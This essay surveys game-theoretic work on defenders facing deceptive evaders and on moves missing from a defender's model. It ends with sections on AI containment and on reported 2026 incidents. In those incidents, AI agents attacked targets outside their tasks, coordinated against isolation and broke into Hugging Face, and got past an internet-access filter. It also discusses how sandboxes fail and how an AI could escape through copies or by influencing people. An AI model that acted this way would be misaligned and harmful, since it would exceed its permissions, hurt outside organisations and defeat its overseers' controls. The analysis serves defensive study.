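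A small change in coverage can make the lie unprofitable. Suppose the defender concludes that both targets are worth the same to the evader, but plays (0.50, 0.49) instead of (0.50, 0.50). An evader with those payoffs would strictly prefer B, so a liar must also attack B to keep up the lie. That attack is worth 0.51 to the liar, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest. If the defender knows that the evader values A at either 3 or 1, both possible evaders now do best by being honest. The change lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.01, and only against the evader that values A at 1.

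The change has to fit the particular lie. The paper also mentions lowering B's coverage by 0.01 in every learned plan. This removes the incentive to steer the defender to maximin, but it also turns (0.75, 0.25) into (0.75, 0.24), at which an honest evader attacks B and the defender loses 0.76. Changing only the plan for equal targets also fails if the evader can invent any payoffs, because it can act as if A were worth 1.01 and still get about 1.49. The defender therefore has to choose the plans for all the possible evaders together.

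Gan, Guo and colleagues give a fast program for this when the defender can list the possible evaders. They first raise all payoffs so that none is negative. Then, for each possible evader, they divide the defender's payoff under a policy by the payoff it would get if that evader were honest. The policy's score is the lowest of these ratios. In the two-target game with two possible evaders, after adding 1 to every payoff, ignoring deception scores 0.67 and the policy with the small change scores 0.98.

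The program picks a score and checks whether any policy can reach it. It takes the possible evaders in order, starting with the one against whom the defender would do best, and gives each a plan that meets the score without tempting any earlier evader to imitate the current one. It then raises or lowers the score and tries again. Under the final policy, every evader on the list does best by being honest. With 5,000 possible evaders and 500 targets, the computation took eight minutes.

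For a defender who has no such list, the researchers propose a heuristic based on the quantal response formula. When targets tie for the evader, the defender chooses at random which one to steer it to, with targets that are better for the defender more likely, instead of always choosing the best one for itself. This doesn't affect an honest evader, who values the tied targets equally, but it hurts a liar. In the two-target game, an evader who pretends that A and B are equal is sent to B half the time, so its average gain falls from 1.5 to 1. The lie is less profitable, but the evader still has an incentive to tell it because 1 is more than 0.75.

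The researchers compared these policies in simulated games, many of them with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 possible evaders. When the evaders' payoffs were random, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. The researchers then added one evader whose payoffs made the game zero-sum, which gave all the others a reason to imitate it. In these games, the defender lost a lot by ignoring deception. The best policy sometimes recovered almost everything the defender would have got from honest evaders, and the heuristic usually did better than ignoring deception but worse than the best policy.

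The danger therefore depends on whether an evader can pass for someone who only wants to do as much harm as possible. A security force can rarely rule out that it is facing such a person.

A defence is harder to compute outside security games. Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that in general Stackelberg games, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a roughly optimal policy of this kind unless P equals NP. They also show that deception can help both sides. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader expects the follower to defect whatever happens, so it defects too and both get −2. If the follower convincingly pretends to like mutual cooperation, the leader cooperates and both get −1. This kind of deception does little to help the defender when the two sides want opposite things, as they mostly do in security.

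### Finding the best lie

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that the follower in any finite Stackelberg game, here the evader, can compute its best lie in polynomial time, even though it may imitate any of the infinitely many possible sets of payoffs.

A follower can make any outcome look like the leader's best option, provided that the outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. Roughly, the follower acts as if it would answer any other commitment in the way that hurts the leader most. Birmpas and colleagues prove that there is always a set of payoffs that would produce such behavior, so the threats need not look suspicious. To find its best lie, the follower then only has to pick the outcome it likes best among those that meet the condition.

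The gain can be very large. Recast as a customs search, one of their examples gives the officer 1 for catching a smuggler and 0 otherwise. The smuggler gets 1 for getting through, 0 if caught, and 0.01 for staying at home. Against an honest smuggler, the officer searches 99% of the time, just rarely enough to make the trip worthwhile, and the smuggler's expected payoff is 0.01.

If the smuggler acts as if staying at home were worth 1, the officer concludes that any chance of a search would keep the smuggler at home. The officer then expects to catch nobody and has no reason to search, so the smuggler gets through every time and earns a hundred times what it would by acting on its true payoffs. The officer is easy to fool partly because its score counts arrests but not the smuggling it prevents.

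These results assume that the follower knows the leader's payoffs. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the follower can manipulate the leader without this knowledge. The follower acts as if it had a different set of payoffs, observes the leader's commitment, and learns something about the leader's payoffs from it. For example, if the follower acts as if one of its actions were always best, the leader's commitment reveals the leader's best response to that action. A polynomial number of such queries is enough for the follower to find the best payoffs to fake.

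The follower needs many false identities so that the leader treats each query as coming from a different person. These are easy to create on a website where anyone can open an account, but not for someone testing harbour patrols. An evader with a copy of the defender's planning software would not need them, because it could query the copy instead.

### A defender who never stops learning

A defender can keep adjusting its plan every day, as a no-regret learner does, instead of settling on one after a few trials. Over time, such a learner's average payoff is at least nearly as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. One popular method, multiplicative weights, adds up what each action would have earned so far and applies the quantal response formula to those totals, so that actions with higher totals are more likely to be chosen.

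In the long run, a no-regret learner's average payoff can't fall below its maximin payoff, because some fixed action would always have done at least that well. But the learner reacts to the past, so an evader who knows this can plan ahead and in effect become the leader.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a player facing any no-regret learner with no redundant actions can get almost its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by openly committing to a mixed strategy. The player repeats the same mixed strategy until the learner settles on its best response.

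In the two-target game, an evader can attack A on 49% of days and B on 51%. The guard learns to stay at B, where more attacks come. The evader then gains 3 on 49% of days, an average of 1.47 a day, and the defender loses an average of 0.49. The result is almost exactly the same as when the evader lies about A's value, but this strategy requires no false payoffs.

Deng and colleagues also identify three cases in which an evader cannot get more than its Stackelberg value in the long run:

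- the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number, as in a zero-sum game
- the learner has only two actions
- the learner meets a stricter standard, called no swap regret

The guard in the two-target game has only two useful actions, so no evader can average more than 1.5 against it.

### Exploiting a learner with three actions

A learner with three actions can do worse at limiting the evader. Multiplicative weights and several other common methods are "mean-based", meaning they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Deng and colleagues prove that in some games an evader can earn a fixed amount more per round than its Stackelberg value against every such learner.

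The following example shows how, using payoffs chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A haulier sends one load a day, either honest or contraband, and customs chooses how thoroughly to check it. Each cell gives the haulier's payoff, then customs' payoff.

| | No checks | Light checks | Full checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest load | 0, 0.1 | −1, 0 | −2, −1 |
| Contraband | 3, −1 | 2, 0 | −2, 1 |

If the haulier must commit to a fixed mixture, it does best by sending contraband on half the days. Light checks are then one of customs' best responses, and the haulier averages 0.5 a day, or 500 over 1,000 days.

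Against a mean-based learner, the haulier can instead send honest loads for 500 days and contraband for the next 500. During the first half, customs learns not to check, since this earns it 0.1 a day. "No checks" keeps the best total for the first 50 days of contraband. After that, light checks have the best total, at 0. Full checks would earn 1 a day against contraband, but their total is −500 after the first half, so it reaches 0 only on the last day. The haulier earns 3 on each of 50 days and 2 on each of 450, a total of 1,050.

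Customs ends with no regret, since its total payoff is 0 and no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 days. A defender who monitors only its own regret would therefore not notice that it had been exploited. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) makes the same general point, that this kind of two-stage schedule can exploit a learner without causing it much regret.

Swap regret would reveal the problem. For each action the learner took, it measures whether a different action would have been better on those same days. Customs made light checks on 450 days, all with contraband, and would have earned 450 more by making full checks on those days.

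A no-swap-regret learner keeps this kind of loss small relative to the number of rounds. Each of its actions must therefore be close to a best response to the evader's average play in the rounds when the learner used that action. In those rounds, the evader gets little more than it could by openly committing to the same average mixture, and that commitment would earn it at most its Stackelberg value. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret method into a no-swap-regret one, so a defender can get this protection by changing its software.

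The protection can take a long time to take effect. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the evader's advantage shrinks very slowly. It also notes that games with private information, or with several moves per round, need stronger conditions than no swap regret. Many real security problems have both features.

Even when the cap works, it limits the evader's gain without guaranteeing the defender a higher payoff. In the two-target game, a no-swap-regret defender held to the Stackelberg result by the evader still loses almost 1/2 a day, twice its loss under the best commitment against known payoffs.

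### How hard it is to exploit a learner fully

Each move the evader makes changes how the learner responds later, so an evader who wants to maximize its total payoff over a long game has to plan the whole sequence of moves. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that no polynomial-time program can always come within a certain small amount per round of the best sequence against a learner that uses multiplicative weights, unless P equals NP. Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which every distance is 1 or 2, into a game against such a learner.

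*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a wide range of mean-based learners. The result holds even if the evader may randomise in every round and has to compete only with the best sequence of non-random actions. In the paper's game, the evader scores by "activating" a node in a network and then "harvesting" it. Activating two linked nodes makes an alarm action attractive to the learner, which stops the evader scoring from those nodes. To score well, the evader has to find a large set of nodes with no links between them, which is a well-known hard problem.

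These theorems are less reassuring for a defender than they seem. They concern specially constructed games that get larger as the number of rounds grows, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make these games easy to solve. The guaranteed gap is also small, at most about 0.02 per round when the evader's reward can be as high as 1. Assos and colleagues list cases that other researchers have solved efficiently, including games with two actions on each side, learners with small memories, and certain auctions and contracts.

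Most importantly, the theorems are only about finding a nearly perfect sequence. The haulier doubled its Stackelberg payoff with a plan that fits in one sentence, and an evader can approach the Stackelberg value by repeating one mixture. The theorems also don't cover no-swap-regret learners, which are protected by the limit on what any evader can gain, not by the difficulty of the calculation.

In zero-sum games, the evader can play almost optimally with a simple strategy but can gain little more than the value of the game. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an evader who makes the best attack each day against the learner's current probabilities comes within the learner's regret of the best possible sequence of attacks. The evader's total also can't exceed the value of the game over all rounds by more than that regret. In the game with targets worth 3 and 1, the standard bound for well-tuned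 multiplicative weights over 10,000 rounds limits the evader to about 0.77 a round, compared with a value of 0.75. In an earlier paper, *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), they construct strategies that collect a surplus of the same order as the bound. A defender who can compute the maximin plan avoids this loss by using it from the start.

Outside zero-sum games, a defender can choose its learning method with a strategic evader in mind. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, study a learner that knows the possible opponents and their probabilities but not which one it faces. The learner announces its method, and the opponent then plays the sequence that is best for itself. They show how to find the best no-regret method in polynomial time. Under this method, the learner offers each possible opponent a pattern of joint play and switches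 to a no-swap-regret method if the opponent departs from it.

Like the policies of Gan, Guo and colleagues, this method depends on a list of the evaders the defender might face. If the actual evader is not on the list, the method may not limit the evader's gains well, but the defender still gets at least its maximin payoff in the long run.

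## Moves missing from the defender's model

A minimax plan protects a defender only against the moves included in the calculation. A guard who tosses a coin each day to choose which of two doors to watch lets an evader in half the time. If the building also has a cellar hatch that the guard doesn't know about, the evader can use it to get in every time. Better random numbers or a faster solver wouldn't help, because they can only improve the choice between the two doors.

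A guard who knew about the hatch would cover each entrance a third of the time, and the evader would succeed on two days in three. A guard can also make the opposite mistake and protect a hatch that is bricked up. The table shows how often the evader succeeds in each case.

| | Hatch open | Hatch bricked up |
|---|---|---|
| Guard's list leaves out the hatch | 100% | 50% |
| Guard's list includes the hatch | 67% | 67% |

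For a guard with two known doors, leaving out a real third door lowers the chance of catching the evader by 33 percentage points, and listing an imaginary one lowers it by 17. With ten known doors, the losses are about 9 points and 1 point. A guard with ten doors should therefore cover a possible eleventh if the chance that it exists is above one in eleven. But the guard can apply this rule only to entrances they have thought of.

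### Each side plays its own version of the game

A hypergame describes such a mistake by giving each player its own version of the game. The versions can differ in who is playing, what they can do and what they want. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who doesn't know that scissors exists. Paper never loses to rock or paper, so that player chooses paper. The opponent knows all three moves, plays scissors and wins every round. The survey compares this "strategic surprise" to a 1979 hypergame analysis of the fall of France in 1940.

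In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that their versions of the game differ, while in a second-level one, at least one player does. If the evader assumes that the guard knows about the hatch, it expects equal coverage everywhere, and its equilibrium plan is to use each entrance a third of the time. It succeeds on only 67% of days. If it realises that the guard has missed the hatch, it can use the hatch and succeed every day. In a Stackelberg game, the evader can find this out by watching, since nobody ever stands at the hatch.

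A defender can keep a mistaken model of the game for a long time. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) points out that players have no reason to revise even mistaken views while everyone does what the others expect. For example, an evader who uses only the two doors until it has something important to steal gives the guard no reason to look for a hatch.

Hypergames are mainly a tool for an outside observer. Bennett and other researchers developed them to analyse conflicts afterwards, when somebody knows what each side failed to consider. The guard can't write down the hypergame in which it overlooks the hatch, because it would have to know about the hatch to do so.

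### Discovering a move

*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which a player adds possibilities they were unaware of. All the learning defenders in the previous section were ruling out possibilities, since every target was on their list from the start.

In Schipper's first example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two things the agent could do, and delegating looks better either way. The agent has a third option she has never considered. He takes it and gets a payoff of 10, while she gets nothing. Both have played rationally, but this can't be an equilibrium, because the manager now knows about the third option and will do the job herself next time.

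Schipper proves that in any finite game of this kind, rational play eventually leads to a version in which nobody discovers anything more. Players may still not know the whole game at that point. In his second example, one player never makes the move that would reveal the other's hidden option, because that move looks bad, so the option stays hidden however often they play.

He also assumes that players care only about the current round. The model leaves out an evader who keeps a move secret for a day when it would gain more, so the theorem is little help in estimating how soon a defender would discover a patient opponent's moves.

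### Settling on the best wrong model

A defender may instead keep the same list of models and choose whichever fits the evidence best. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) studies players who learn this way when none of the models on their list is true. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs, and believes only in the listed models that best fit what it observes.

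The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), measures how far a model is from the truth, where *p* is the true probability of each observation and *q* is its probability under the model. Suppose an alarm sounds in 30% of attacks, but the defender considers only two possibilities, 10% and 40%. The divergence is 0.154 for the first and 0.022 for the second, so the defender comes to believe the second. If the alarm sounds in 30 of the first 100 attacks, the odds in favour of 40% rise by a factor of about 540,000, and the defender becomes almost certain of a wrong figure.

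Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They assume that at least one model on each player's list gives every possible observation a positive probability. When every model on a list gives zero probability to something that happens, all the divergences are infinite, and there may be no equilibrium.

Bayesian updating can fail when the defender's models omit a move. Suppose every model on the list has thieves coming through the doors. If the guard finds the hatch open, Bayes' rule can't update the models, because each one gave this observation a probability of zero. If the guard finds only that goods are gone, the update is possible but can lead to a harmful conclusion. The model that fits best may be one in which the guard lets every thief through a door, so the owner dismisses a guard who did nothing wrong and the hatch stays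 open.

### An automated defender with a wrong model

*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of learning to computer security. Its motivating example is NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017. Many organisations treated it as ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. NotPetya's makers had designed it to destroy data, and the misunderstanding delayed an effective response.

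In their game, an attacker tries to take over a network one server at a time. At each step it either attacks or waits. The defender either restores the servers, which interrupts service to customers, or waits. The attacker sees everything, while the defender sees only security alerts. The defender has a list of possible values for whatever it is unsure of, such as the chance that an attack succeeds. It updates the probability of each value as alerts come in, then picks a value according to those probabilities and looks a few steps ahead to choose an action.

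Hammar and colleagues prove that the defender's beliefs concentrate on the values that fit best, provided the true values stop changing. If play also settles, it settles on a version of Berk-Nash equilibrium, but play may never settle.

Looking *ℓ* steps ahead limits the gap between the defender's cost and the best possible cost to at most 2*γ*^*ℓ*/(1 − *γ*) times the original gap, where *γ* is the weight of a cost one step later relative to a cost now. If *γ* is 0.9, this guarantees an improvement only when the defender looks at least 29 steps ahead. The bound holds only if the defender's model predicts the game correctly over those steps, and the computation grows exponentially with their number.

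The researchers tested the method in five scenarios, four of them simulated. When the defender had two possible values for how far ahead the attacker plans, it found the right one after five steps. When it had two possible numbers of customers, it took 18 steps. In another scenario, the true chance of a successful attack was not on the defender's list, and the defender settled on the values that fit best. The more wrong the defender was about the attacker's planning or the number of customers, the higher its costs were.

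The fifth scenario used a working copy of a network with 64 virtual servers and compared the new method with Snort, a widely used intrusion-detection program. Halfway through, the mix of alerts changed. The new method and Snort's more lenient setting blocked the fewest customers, while the new method and Snort's stricter setting blocked the most attack traffic. This result is useful for a defender in a changing network, but both mixes of alerts were on the defender's list from the start.

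In all five scenarios, the defender's game included every kind of move the attacker could make. The attacker always either waited or attacked with a technique from a fixed list of known ones. The proofs have the same limit as Esponda and Pouzo's. The method can correct a wrong number in the defender's model but cannot add a missing kind of move.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

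Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, has described what a weaker player can still know about a stronger one. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a character much more intelligent than himself. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play equally well by making those moves. Most people can't do this, but they can still predict that Deep Blue will beat them.

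The article uses an imaginary second program, RandomBlue, to show how this differs from ordinary uncertainty. At each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

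A defender should therefore take a strange move by a capable evader as a bad sign, even if it looks like a mistake. But being unable to predict the evader doesn't mean the defender's list of moves is incomplete. The guard with two doors never knows which one the evader will choose, and the minimax plan works anyway. In chess, every legal move is on the list, but people still lose to Deep Blue because nobody can calculate the minimax strategy for so large a game.

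*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses a broader idea, calling an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say clearly what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

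### Whether cleverness brings new moves

A cleverer chess player has the same 20 opening moves as anyone else but chooses better among them. *real is rich*, an Alignment Forum page, points out that a real game of chess offers many other ways to win, such as bribing the opponent or switching pieces while nobody is looking. Any model that contains only the rules of chess leaves these out. But switching pieces doesn't require skill at chess or unusual intelligence.

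The page also proposes that people should give almost any superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable. It doesn't calculate that figure, but having a number makes a vague claim definite enough to argue about. *rich domain* gives a more useful test. A setting is rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to search for the best strategies, and if we don't know enough about how it works to firmly rule out particular outcomes. The internet meets both conditions, and noughts and crosses on paper meets neither.

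Even a process with no understanding can find an unlisted move in a rich setting. The same page describes an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by trial and error. It was supposed to produce a clock circuit but arrived at an arrangement of transistors that worked as a radio. Yudkowsky also notes that a program less capable than people can still surprise them, because it searches where they find it hard to look.

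Cleverness matters more in a computer network, where nobody has a complete list of the flaws in the software. Suppose a network has ten ways in that its defenders don't know about. A searcher with a 5% chance of finding each one has a 40% chance of finding at least one. A better searcher, with a 20% chance for each, finds at least one 89% of the time. If the defenders remove eight of the ten, the figures fall to 10% and 36%. If they remove all ten, the better searcher has no advantage. (The example treats the chances as independent, which is kind to the searcher if all the flaws are hard to find for the same reason.)

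Greater ability raises the chance of finding an unlisted move only where such moves exist, and a patient or lucky searcher of ordinary ability may find one too. A more extreme possibility is *strong uncontainability*, in which the evader relies on facts that the defender doesn't know. A person from the 10th century could suggest cooling a house by diverting a stream through it. But the same person would have no reason to think an air conditioner would work, even after seeing the plans, because it depends on facts about pressure and electricity that they don't know. A defender who lacks the relevant facts could likewise read the evader's full plan and still approve it.

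One reason to expect an AI system to find moves missing from the defender's model is that people in every earlier century were ignorant of something important. But people in the 20th century knew more than people in the 10th because they had a thousand years of further experiments and inventions behind them, not because they were a more intelligent species, and an AI system would also have to get its new facts from somewhere. The argument is stronger for human psychology, where people keep finding surprising ways to influence each other, than for chemistry, where nobody expects even a superintelligence to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

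### Tests and incidents in 2026

There is now some evidence about AI agents that go outside the limits of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web reported the results in September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

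This is the clearest sign that the problem grows with ability, because two models differed so much in the same test. But the comparison doesn't separate ability from willingness, since Sol may have been able to attack more often than it did. The targets were also outside the model's instructions, but the testers had built them as part of the simulation.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

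The testers were wrong to model the agents as separate players, when many could act as a team, and to leave real companies off the list of targets. The coordination and the break-in took skill and are better evidence of capable planning than a simple leak would be. But human intruders also work in teams and break into companies, so the incident doesn't show that the agents reasoned better than the people guarding against them.

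Anthropic's case was more a matter of ordinary error. At the end of July 2026, the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, the testers had set up the tests wrongly. A model needs some skill to break into an organisation, but it can use a connection the testers left open without outthinking anyone.

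On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The filter evidently did not cover every route. The report is weak evidence that the agent reasoned better than the defender, because an agent that tries many routes can find a gap without understanding why it is there.

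A defender could address the kind of mistake Anthropic described by carefully checking a test's connections, however intelligent the model is. These checks would do less against agents that find new ways to combine permitted connections.

### Shortening the list

The defender's most direct response is to leave the evader fewer moves. In the network with ten unknown ways in, removing eight of them cut the better searcher's chance of success by more than half, and the defender didn't need to match its ability. Defenders can often remove moves they haven't identified. For example, uninstalling a program removes all its flaws, including undiscovered ones.

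A defender can restrict an AI system's moves by running it in a sandbox, a computer environment with tightly limited connections to anything else. *strong uncontainability* asks whether a sandbox can leave so few options that none of them is interesting, and whether the most confidence a defender could have in a sandbox is nearer 20% or 80%. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were supposedly isolated, so a defender can't assume a restriction works just because it's in the plan. A sandbox also makes the system less useful. If people read the system's answers and act on them, it can still make moves by influencing those people.

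Another way to shorten the list is to protect what the entrances lead to. If everything worth stealing is in one safe, the guard can stand beside it, and the evader gains nothing from an unknown hatch. This works only if the evader has to come to the safe, which may not be true if the target is information that has copies elsewhere.

### Limits that don't depend on a list

Physical limits can let a defender rule out a result without listing the ways to achieve it. Suppose an AI system's files take up a terabyte and the only cable out of the building carries at most one megabit a second. Sending the files takes about 93 days, whatever program sends them. The system might send a smaller version of itself sooner, but it can't exceed the cable's capacity.

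Computing power and electricity work in the same way. An AI system can't run without processors, which need electricity. A room with electricity for 100 processors can't run 1,000 of the same kind. These limits apply only to one place, however, and a copy that has reached another data centre uses that centre's electricity. The defender also has to be right that the cable is the only way out, as the accidental radio shows. But inspecting a room for cables and transmitters is much easier than listing everything a program might do.

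Physics limits how far ahead some events can be predicted. AI Impacts explains that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disc, so no evader, however intelligent, can predict the ball's path after that point.

### Reserves and updates

A defender can also reserve some effort for moves that nobody has listed. Suppose that on one day in five, the guard leaves the two doors and walks round the whole building, with a one-in-four chance of catching an intruder at any entrance. The evader's chance of success rises from 50% to 55% at the doors and falls from 100% to 95% at the hatch. The walks reduce the average number of break-ins only if the evader is more likely than not to know of another way in.

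This reserve is weak because a single guard has to leave the doors to provide it. A second guard who waits inside and answers any alarm would protect against entry by any route without reducing coverage of the doors, provided the alarm goes off however the intruder got in.

Deciding how much to spend on reserves is hard because the defender has to value something unknown. Schipper suggests adding a placeholder move called "something" to the model. In one of his examples, two players with the same interests can stop and get 4 each. One of them could make a move that would reveal a better option, but the move seems to be worth only 3, so that player stops. A player who suspects that "something" good lies behind the move tries it and discovers the option. As Schipper acknowledges, the theory doesn't explain where the value of "something" comes from, so the defender has to use judgement to set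 it.

Finally, the defender can add each missing move to the model after the evader first uses it. If there are ten unknown ways in and the defender closes each one after its first use, the evader can get in through them at most ten times. That may be acceptable for a shop that loses a few goods each time, but it does not protect against an evader who needs to succeed only once.

Updating also requires the defender to notice what happened. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.
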